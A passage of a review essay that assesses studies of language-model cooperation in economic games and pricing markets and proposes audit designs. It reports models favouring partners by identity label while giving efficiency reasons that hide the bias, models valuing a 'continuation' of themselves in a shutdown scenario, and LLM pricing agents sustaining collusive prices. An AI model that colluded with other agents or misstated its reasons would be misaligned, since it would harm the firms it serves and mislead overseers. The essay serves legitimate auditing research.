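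The rise in cooperation among Google's models is easier to trust because it appears across three successive Flash models in the same part of the audit, at 8.3, 28.5 and 56.8 per cent. Cooperation also came to depend more on what the partner had done. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 12.5 to 83.6 per cent after a partner cooperated, but fell from 6.1 to 0.3 per cent after a partner defected. Among the larger models, cooperation fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

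Neither developer's models show a trend that would predict how the next one will behave. Behavior can also change greatly from one version to the next, as when cooperation more than doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. An audit result therefore applies only to the version tested, which is a reason to retest after updates.

### The last round and the response to defection

Three of Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of final rounds. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dropped from 61 per cent in round nine to 32 in round ten, the last. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 79.2 per cent in round five to 55.6 in round nine, and was at 56.9 in round ten. Its final-round rate was probably held down because several of the scripted opponents had been defecting, and Opus seldom cooperates after a defection.

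Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of its 61 games in round nine and in none of them in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 62.5 per cent at the start to 30.4 per cent in round nine and zero in round ten, although Affonso's summary describes the newest Google models as cooperating throughout until the last round. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a similar last-round drop, from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent.

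Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models build trust in order to exploit it. The moves could also have simpler explanations. A Claude model may just keep reciprocating without working out that the last round is different, a possibility Affonso acknowledges. An auditor could check by asking the model, in a separate run, which move earns more in the last round. If it answers correctly and still cooperates, it isn't cooperating out of ignorance. The Gemini models may not have planned to defect from the start, since a player that cares only about its own payoff will defect in the last round either way.

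The audit also sorts models by how they respond to a partner's cooperation or defection. "Strict reciprocators" cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after defection. "Grudge-holders" also cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation, but less than 3 per cent after defection. GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder, though the paper's table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

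A more serious difficulty concerns Affonso's comparison of the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger. These two rules differ only once a partner that has defected goes back to cooperating. The published rates can't isolate that case because they pool all the rounds that follow a partner's cooperation, whatever the model itself had done. They do show that conditional cooperation, meaning more cooperation after a partner cooperates than after it defects, was strong in the Claude and Gemini 3 models and almost absent in GPT-5 Nano. Llama 3.3 70B instead cooperated more after a defection.

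### Four Chinese developers

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 by having each model write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in prose instead of choosing moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each wording of the task. In earlier studies, each developer's own model converted the prose into code, so poorly written code could be mistaken for a strategic choice. Zúñiga Bolívar used GPT-5.4 Mini for every conversion, which keeps differences in coding ability out of the comparison.

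The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds, and a simulation of evolution used their payoffs. It started with twelve agents, four of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, until one attitude had taken over. If the attitudes were equally successful, aggression would win a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that aggression won.

| | Direct wording | Real-world story | Strategy revised by the model | Direct wording, 10% of moves flipped |
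|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 13 | 16 | 42 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 21 | 23 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 18 | 13 | 28 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 14 | 12 | 44 |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's laboratory matters more than its country. With the direct wording, the four Chinese models averaged 5.0 per cent. Four Western models from earlier work had the same average, with three at 2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the Western strategies went through different converters, but it does not support treating Chinese models as a bloc.

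The further claim that Kimi and Qwen resist aggression while DeepSeek and GLM give way to it depends on the first column. In the story version, DeepSeek has the lowest figure. Qwen has the lowest figure in the first column but the highest when the program flips a tenth of the moves at random. The column with random flips would matter more to a firm whose agents sometimes misread each other.

The figures also probably do not measure disposition. The prompt told every model to write aggressive strategies, and the simulation then measured how well these did against the same model's cooperative ones. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated, so its cooperative strategies retaliated. The aggressors earned about 1 point a round against them, while cooperators earned 3 with each other. Aggression rarely took over because Qwen's aggressive strategies were crude, and this is not evidence that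 Qwen prefers cooperation. The shared converter removes differences in coding, but not differences in skill at designing strategies. Asking each model to choose a strategy, without specifying an attitude, would come closer to measuring its disposition.

The statistical tests also treat the 500 runs as the sample, although all the runs draw on the same 75 strategies. The tests therefore can't measure how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set. In a check on the converter, DeepSeek V4 reconverted 8 of each set of 75 strategies, and aggression's share moved by at most 4 points. This is only partly reassuring, because nine tenths of the code had not changed.

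### Whether reasoning reduces cooperation

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Some experiments suggest that people are more generous when they decide quickly than when they deliberate, though psychologists dispute the interpretation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in models. They first tested GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game for four players, in which a contribution of 100 points is doubled and split equally, so the contributor gets 50 back. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but in only 33 when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58 per cent.

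They then compared four pairs of models, with and without built-in reasoning, over 100 trials of each game.

| Without → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
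| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The two largest falls are in the OpenAI and Google pairs. Google's is less certain because Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of 400 trials and may simply have been choosing the first option. Option A was always the move that helped the group, by contributing or by punishing a cheat. GPT-4o was not just choosing the first option, since it declined to punish in 87 of 100 trials of one game. The study's most consistent result is from the dictator game, where reasoning reduced giving in all four pairs, by 8 to 21 points. That game has no ordered options, so a preference for the first option can't explain the result.

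Li and Shirado also ran groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points and groups of o1 gained 740. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so full cooperation would gain 4,000, and the two results correspond to contribution rates of about 98 and 19 per cent. In groups with two of each model, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below half. However, o1 contributed more when GPT-4o was in the group.

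In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result among its members. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

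| Player | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
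| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every model without reasoning, but the reasoning models' rates of free-riding ranged from 69 per cent to zero. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode and settled on contributing about half its tokens. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each played only one game, while the others played five. Larger contributions didn't always bring larger earnings. Agents using GPT-4o-mini, a model without reasoning, averaged 626 tokens over the game, less than those using o3-mini at low effort (660) or medium effort (644).

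Other comparisons find no such effect. Affonso tested three pairs in the same part of the audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than V3, at 36.6 per cent against 31.0 per cent. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found no average effect of reasoning among 41 open-weight models.

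A possible explanation for these differing results is that reasoning helps a model find the move that earns it the most. That move is defection in a single round, but cooperation often earns more over ten rounds with a partner who can retaliate, so reasoning need not reduce cooperation there. This would explain why R1 cooperated less than V3 in Li and Shirado's one-round public goods game and slightly more in Affonso's mostly ten-round games. It also fits *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), in which reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 tended to give more weight to the partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. It does not fit o1-mini well, because that model free-rode for 15 rounds although it could have joined a group that rewarded contributors.

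Li and Shirado propose that reasoning models carry over a competitive outlook from poker programs, whose designers wanted to beat people at a zero-sum game. The historical link is weak, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers some evidence of such an outlook. Agents lost nothing by helping in that experiment, so payoffs gave them no reason to withhold help. Yet OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, and both o3 and GPT-5-mini began to talk of trades in a setting that had no market, though the words alone don't establish the cause.

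Developers' training probably matters too. With thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points in the two dilemmas. This comparison isolates reasoning better than comparing GPT-4o with o1, which also differ in other ways. Training can't explain everything, because GPT-4o became far less cooperative when it only had to write out steps. Together, the experiments support the claim that reasoning has made some models, mainly OpenAI's and Google's from 2024 and early 2025, much less cooperative in one-round dilemmas, which is a narrower claim than the papers' titles make. They don't show a general fall in cooperation in repeated games.

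Turning reasoning off does not reliably prevent cooperation from collapsing. In one of the dilemmas in *The Memory Curse*, Llama 4 Scout without explicit reasoning cooperated 0.2 per cent of the time when the prompt showed one past round, 99.3 per cent when it showed three, and never when it showed five.

### Comparing models with people

Affonso puts the human cooperation rate at 37 per cent, near the middle of the models' range. That figure comes from prisoner's dilemmas played once, whereas the models' rates come mostly from ten-round games, in which partners can reward cooperation. Comparing them therefore can't show that a model cooperates more or less than people would in the same games.

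In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models the same 121 one-round games that more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and mutual defection 5, while the other two payoffs varied, so the set included both prisoner's dilemmas and games in which cooperation was the better move. On average, people cooperated 48 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 40 per cent. Llama's rates across the games had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium. Qwen2.5 7B followed the equilibrium instead, with a correlation of 0.93.

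Despite the correlation of 0.89, Llama's rate in a typical game is still about 18 points from the human rate. The resemblance also depends partly on the procedure. When Llama had to give a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after the researchers rewrote the instructions, led the model through the reasoning in steps and used Qwen to discard answers with logical errors. In this case, more reasoning brought a model closer to people. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have registered predictions for 320 more games that no human participants had played, which will be a better test than fitting known results.

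The human average also combines quite different types of player. The original experimenters found that 30 per cent of the festival visitors tried to stay ahead of the other player, 17 per cent nearly always cooperated, and most of the rest followed optimistic or pessimistic rules. A model that cooperates 48 per cent of the time in every game would match the human average but resemble hardly any individual players.

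Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compare models with people and reported that models consistently differ by being fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, more cooperation means moving away from equilibrium, so almost any difference would fit this pattern. Teo could extract differences from only a few of the studies. The only firm figures for cooperation are 65 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 37 per cent for people.

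Teo proposes that the divergence arises because people start from the rational solution but depart from it when they can't do the full calculation, whereas models retrieve the textbook solution to a familiar game. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection fits this account, but two other results don't. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, further than people were from the textbook rate of zero for a single dilemma, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in final rounds.

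### The newest models

Developers have since replaced all the models in these comparisons with newer ones. A search of preprints by model name in early December 2026 found no results from the standard games for the Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. The closest recent work, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026), tests a set of frontier models in its own simulated environment, so its results can't extend Affonso's series.

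Perrault and Wilder tell a model that it is one of many running on a platform, that each must pay 10 credits a round for its computing, and that any whose balance falls below zero will be shut down. In one version, the model has 9 credits and another model has 20, and the first model chooses which package of paid tasks the two will carry out. Perrault and Wilder want to learn why one model helps another. A model that cares about a copy of itself should keep helping when their interests conflict, while one that helps because they share a goal should stop. They found that the causes of behaviour differed substantively between models, but they warn that current models' dispositions are not very stable and that changing the framing or the suggested role can alter their behaviour dramatically.

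## How models respond to a partner's moves and identity

A buying agent may offer a supplier's agent good terms because that agent has kept its promises, or because both agents run on the same model. The firm paying for the buying agent would probably welcome the first reason and object to the second. If every partner in an audit is a copy of the model, the auditor can't tell which reason explains the good terms.

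### Noticing a change of opponent

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 strategies collected since Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, or better. In another experiment, the researchers changed the opponent's strategy mid-game and counted how many rounds the models, and ten people playing under the same conditions, took to recover.

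The paper is inconsistent about whether models or people adapted faster. According to the abstract, the models rivalled or surpassed people, but according to the introduction, they adapted more slowly. The results table supports the abstract, with the best model adapting in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The text also says people cooperated more after the switch, but the table shows a cooperation rate of 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

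I would not settle the matter by trusting the table, because it has problems of its own.

The paper lists recovery times for opponents that never switched, so it is unclear what "recovery" means. It also reports that the model cooperated in 81.4 per cent of moves against those opponents and had a payoff of 4.25. Under the stated payoffs, cooperating earns at most 3 and defecting at most 5, so a player with that cooperation rate can average no more than 3.37 a round, which is less than the reported figure. Returning to earlier levels of cooperation would also be the wrong response to an opponent that now always defects. The experiment shows that models change their play after a switch, but it can't support a comparison with people.

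### What a model believes about its opponent

To adapt well, a model has to work out what kind of opponent it faces. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies this process in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt included the last ten rounds and a note that the game would probably continue. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked the model which type of opponent it faced and what it would play, and read the answers from its token probabilities.

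The model's belief about its opponent usually stabilized before its choice of move did. In one game against the opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the other 23. Defecting is the most profitable response once it is clear that the opponent will always cooperate.

The model did much worse against tit-for-tat. It ended almost half the rounds with the wrong belief about its opponent's strategy, and in 94.6 per cent of those it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect and kept defecting. The researchers point out that this isn't always faulty inference, since ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent. But the model could have told them apart by cooperating once. With the usual payoffs, a player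 who does this loses 1 point, but against tit-for-tat it can then earn 3 points a round instead of 1.

A model can also play well while being wrong about its opponent. The model identified the random opponent only 26 per cent of the time, yet gave the best move a probability of 0.87, because defection is the best reply to any opponent that doesn't react to its moves.

### Contributions that ignore the risk

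The strongest evidence against adaptation comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), in which several of the researchers behind the FAIRGAME extension tested five commercial models in a group game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. They keep whatever they have left if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, they lose everything with probability *p*.

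If the players split the target equally, each gives 20 and is certain to keep 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half and by just reaching the target when *p* is above one half. In self-play, four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target half the time at a risk of 0.9 and never at 0.1.

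Some of this behavior comes from the prompt, which never stated the player's goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20.0 to 1.4. Both still gave about 20 at a risk of 0.1, as a very cautious player might. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the equal share at high risk.

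The researchers also had each model play with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the model's help, so the model's best response in both cases is to give nothing. The figures in brackets are units given after the outcome was certain.

| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
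|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

The paper's title overstates these results. When partners gave fixed amounts, the partner's type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. These models ignored the risk. Risk and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5 per cent of the variation, compared with half for a player who always made the best response. Claude gave about twice as much to generous partners as to stingy ones, as a conditional cooperator would. GPT gave less to generous partners than to stingy ones, which is closer to free-riding. Neither model found the best reply. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games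 with scripted partners, and in all 186 the equal share happened to be optimal.

### Fixed depth and changing beliefs

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that models don't revise their play during a game. In level-*k* theory, a level-0 player acts without strategy, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, and so on. When players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, and level-0 guesses average 50, a level-1 player guesses 33.3 and a level-2 player guesses 22.2. Teo tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at six sizes and argues that a model's size sets its level, which then stays fixed for the whole game. The largest model fits this badly, because it guessed 44.4 at every temperature, higher than a level-1 player would.

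Teo's other evidence comes from a ten-round public goods game for four players with 20 tokens each. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every model size. The models did respond, however, when Teo told them the others' average contribution. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on temperature, which is close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7.

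Teo concludes that the models know how to respond to others but don't update as the game goes on. Experiments with groups of identical agents can't establish this. Suppose each of four players contributes 5 tokens plus half of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If all four start with 10, they will contribute 10 in every round, even though they all update each time. The players' responses become visible only after someone contributes a different amount.

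A player can also reason to a fixed depth and still learn. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to the moves of people and models. All the programs behaved as level-1 players, since they predicted the opponent's next move without considering how the opponent might be predicting them. They based these predictions on the opponent's past moves, and the programs fitted to Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 tracked more complex patterns than those fitted to people.

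The differences between the games explain much of the apparent conflict. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model can look adaptive by answering defection with defection. In the collective-risk game, matching its partners' moves in this way leads it to contribute most when they have made its contribution unnecessary. Teo's models were also smaller and older than the commercial ones. But the differences between the games don't explain Qwen3-235B's failure to respond to the stakes. It usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups missed the target. At a risk of 0.9, a player in that position who contributes keeps 20 if the others do too, while one who skips has an expected payoff of 2.2.

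### Why similarity can justify cooperation

A player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma has no earlier moves to respond to, but it may know something about its partner. If the two players always make the same choice, they earn 3 points each by cooperating or 1 point each by defecting, so cooperation is better. If they match only some of the time, the better choice depends on what the partner does when they don't match. If the partner makes the same choice with probability *b* and defects otherwise, cooperating earns 3*b* and defecting earns 1, so cooperation pays when *b* is above one third. If the partner instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't match, defecting earns *b* + 5(1 − *b*), and cooperation pays only when *b* is above five sevenths.

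Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory lets a player treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and since one player's move doesn't change the other's, it recommends defection however similar the players are. The evidential view is easier to defend for two copies of a model than for two people, because the same computation may produce both moves.

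Kundu and colleagues tested nine models with prompts that stated a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in seven of ten replies, but never cooperated at higher scores. The drop disappeared when the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score.

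The models' written reasoning mostly presented cooperation as the best way to maximise their own payoff, and seldom mentioned the players' combined payoff. If that reasoning reflects how the models actually decide, a high cooperation rate with similar partners isn't evidence of goodwill, and the rate should fall when the partner is less similar.

Most of the models also did not check whether the score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

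Real similarity scores caused a related problem, because the choice of measure largely determined whether the same models cooperated. When the researchers calculated similarity from agreement on moral questions, pairs of models averaged 1.73 points, in a game where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2. When they used agreement on a very hard exam instead, the average was 1.02. It rose to 1.62 when the models judged their own similarity from each other's exam answers and explanations.

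### Regard for another model's welfare

A model may also help a partner for the partner's own sake. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) use "welfare regard" to mean a tendency to consider another's possible welfare for its own sake, whether or not the other is useful. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, placed five models in seven work settings. For example, a manager model could comfort a subagent after a hostile code review, and a coworker could give up places in a computing queue.

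On average, Claude Opus 4.8 acted in a way consistent with welfare regard 38 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3. This ranking depends on the mix of settings. Claude offered comfort more readily than material help, while GPT did the reverse. Grok almost never comforted anyone but was the most willing to give up its queue places. A firm whose agents share computing resources would learn more from the queue result than from the average.

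Claude and Gemini showed more regard for their own model families, and Grok showed less for other Grok models. A responder's average rates for its own family and for others differed by up to 13 percentage points. Cassel and colleagues varied the partner's model and its label separately in a procurement task to find the cause. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51 per cent of cases, and to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5 in 15 per cent. Only the label had a significant effect. A supplier could therefore get better terms from such an agent by giving its own agent a false label. Claude usually cited efficiency when it shared and its own task when it refused, so its explanations wouldn't reveal the bias.

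The researchers also tested what else changed Claude's behaviour:

- **Cost.** As a monitor of hostile conversations, Claude always intervened when doing so left fewer than three others unreviewed, and less often as that number rose. This result covers only the three of six conversations in which cost made a difference.
- **Size.** When asked to run potentially distressing experiments on 66 open models, Claude voiced more concern about larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It dismissed one small subject with the remark that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue".
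- **Distress.** Claude kept to its own task when a struggling peer expressed up to moderate distress, and almost always abandoned it to help when the distress was high or extreme.

The distress messages were scripted and everything else stayed the same, so the wording caused Claude to help. Concern for the peer's welfare may not be the reason, since Claude might be following human manners or avoiding text that resembles suffering. Cassel and colleagues therefore claim only that the conduct is consistent with regard for welfare. The partner's role also mattered. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted a subagent in 43 per cent of cases but a peer in only 14 per cent.

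### Varying identity and incentives separately

Perrault and Wilder use a simulated platform, where models earn credits to pay for their own computing, to narrow down why a model cooperates. They vary how useful cooperation is while keeping the partner the same, and vary the partner's description while keeping cooperation equally useful. If a model becomes more generous once future partners can see its choices, it is probably protecting its reputation. If it becomes more generous when only the partner's description changes, and the new description promises no extra benefit, reputation can't be the reason.

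GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 gave away more credits when their choices were public, but Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. It already valued most partners' credits as highly as its own, which suggests it wasn't cooperating to earn future rewards.

The researchers described the partner as a copy of the model's whole context and called it either a "continuation" or a "fork", so that only its identity varied. GPT often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as regard for others that grows with closeness. It could equally be self-interest, if the model takes a continuation to be itself, or a reaction to a single word, which invariance tests look for. The comparison rules out a difference in usefulness as the explanation, but it can't show whose interests the model is serving.

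In a third condition, the models were told that each model's score would be the credits it earned, averaged over many simulated runs. Copies of the same model could therefore gain by favouring one another. Fable began to value its copies' credits above those of other partners, while GPT and GLM mostly kept more for themselves. A change in incentives can thus produce favouritism that a model did not show before.

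### Choosing partners for an audit

An audit with one kind of partner measures only how a model responds to that partner. In self-play, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every collective-risk game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because each Gemini copy contributed exactly an equal share of the target, which left no margin when a partner stopped contributing.

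An auditor can separate the effect of a partner's moves from the effect of its identity by pairing every script with every label. The scripts could be always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, and the labels could be the model's own family, another developer's model and no name. Comparing scripts under the same label would measure how the model responds to moves, and comparing labels on the same script would measure how it responds to identity. With tit-for-tat, a label that changes the model's first move also changes the script's next move, so later differences between labels could reflect either identity or moves. The other two scripts avoid this problem because their moves don't depend on the model's.

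The auditor would need 360 games, 40 for each of the nine combinations. These would cost about $12 at the highest price Han and colleagues paid for ten-round games.

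## Testing for collusion by forcing one player to deviate

Two pricing agents that both charge high prices may never give each other anything to react to, just like two copies of a model that cooperate in every round. Whether the agents are colluding depends on how each would respond if the other cut its price, which a log of steady high prices doesn't show.

In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Each firm could win customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, so high prices last only if each firm expects to lose more from a price cut than it gains. Enforcement is a response by a rival that makes a price cut unprofitable.

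High prices alone don't prove collusion, because they can also come from mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which learning algorithms chose how much to produce. The algorithms produced less than competitive firms would, which raises prices, and those with no memory and no concern for future profits produced the least. An algorithm that can't remember a rival's cheating can't punish it, so these algorithms had probably failed to learn the most profitable output. A firm whose agent overprices by mistake loses profit and so has a reason to fix it, but agents that enforce a high price make money for their owners.

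### A price index

The main studies of pricing agents use nearly the same game. Two firms each pay 1 to make a unit and set a price every period. Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and a firm that undercuts its rival gains some of the customers, not all of them. If the game lasted one period, both firms would charge 1.473 in the Nash equilibrium, which serves as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. The price index measures where the average price lies between these two:

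price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, so two firms charging 1.81 have an index of 0.75. It can also go above 1. Two firms charging 2.50 would have an index of 2.27 but earn less than they would at the competitive price, because most customers would buy nothing. Researchers therefore often calculate a profit index in the same way.

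### Learning algorithms and GPT-4

Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs play this game, in 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Here the actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each program picked prices at random at first and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate, updating its table after every period. The programs started with no information about the market and no instruction to collude. After hundreds of thousands of periods or more, they settled on prices that brought profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

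The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, after which both went back to their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in response, and in most cases the two were back at their earlier prices after five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the first cut. This punishment made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs that had no memory or gave little weight to the future earned little more than competitive profits, as theory predicts for players that can't punish or aren't deterred by punishment.

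Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4. Each agent received up to 100 past periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

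The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two prompts. In one prompt, they warned the agent not to undermine profitability, and in the other, they pointed out that a firm usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first produced higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. This is good evidence that an agent's notes affect its prices, but an agent whose notes are about avoiding price wars may still not start one when its rival cheats.

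To look for punishment, the researchers estimated how closely each agent's price followed its rival's previous price. When the rival's price was 1.00 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.10 lower with the first prompt and 0.02 lower with the second. They interpreted this as a pattern of reward and punishment. But a firm that cares only about its current profit also charges less when its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the same regression on an agent that had no reason to punish its rival, because they had told it to ignore future profits. They got 0.21, about twice GPT-4's figure with the first prompt.

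### A price cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu adapted the forced price cut to language models. Because a model's answers vary at random, a rival might coincidentally change its price after a cut. Their audit removes most of this noise by comparing two versions of the same market.

1. Run the market for a while, then save its state, including both agents' histories and notes.
2. Copy the market, and give both versions the same future random draws, including the seeds that control the models' sampling.
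3. In the copy, replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period.
4. Let both versions continue for several periods, with the agents free to set their own prices.
5. Measure how much lower the rival's next price is in the copy than in the original, and divide by the size of the cut. A full match gives 1 and no response gives 0.
6. Compare the cheating agent's total profit in the two versions, with later periods discounted by 5 per cent each.

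In their example, firms A and B both charge 1.81, and the auditor makes A charge 1.63 in the copy. B matches the full cut one period later. The table also shows A's profit per potential customer, calculated from the game's demand formula, assuming A immediately returns to 1.81.

| | A's price: original, copy | B's price: original, copy | A's profit: original, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the cut** | 1.81, 1.81 | 1.81, 1.81 | 0.328, 0.328 |
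| **Period of the cut** | 1.81, 1.63 | 1.81, 1.81 | 0.328, 0.367 |
| **Next period** | 1.81, 1.81 | 1.81, 1.63 | 0.328, 0.230 |

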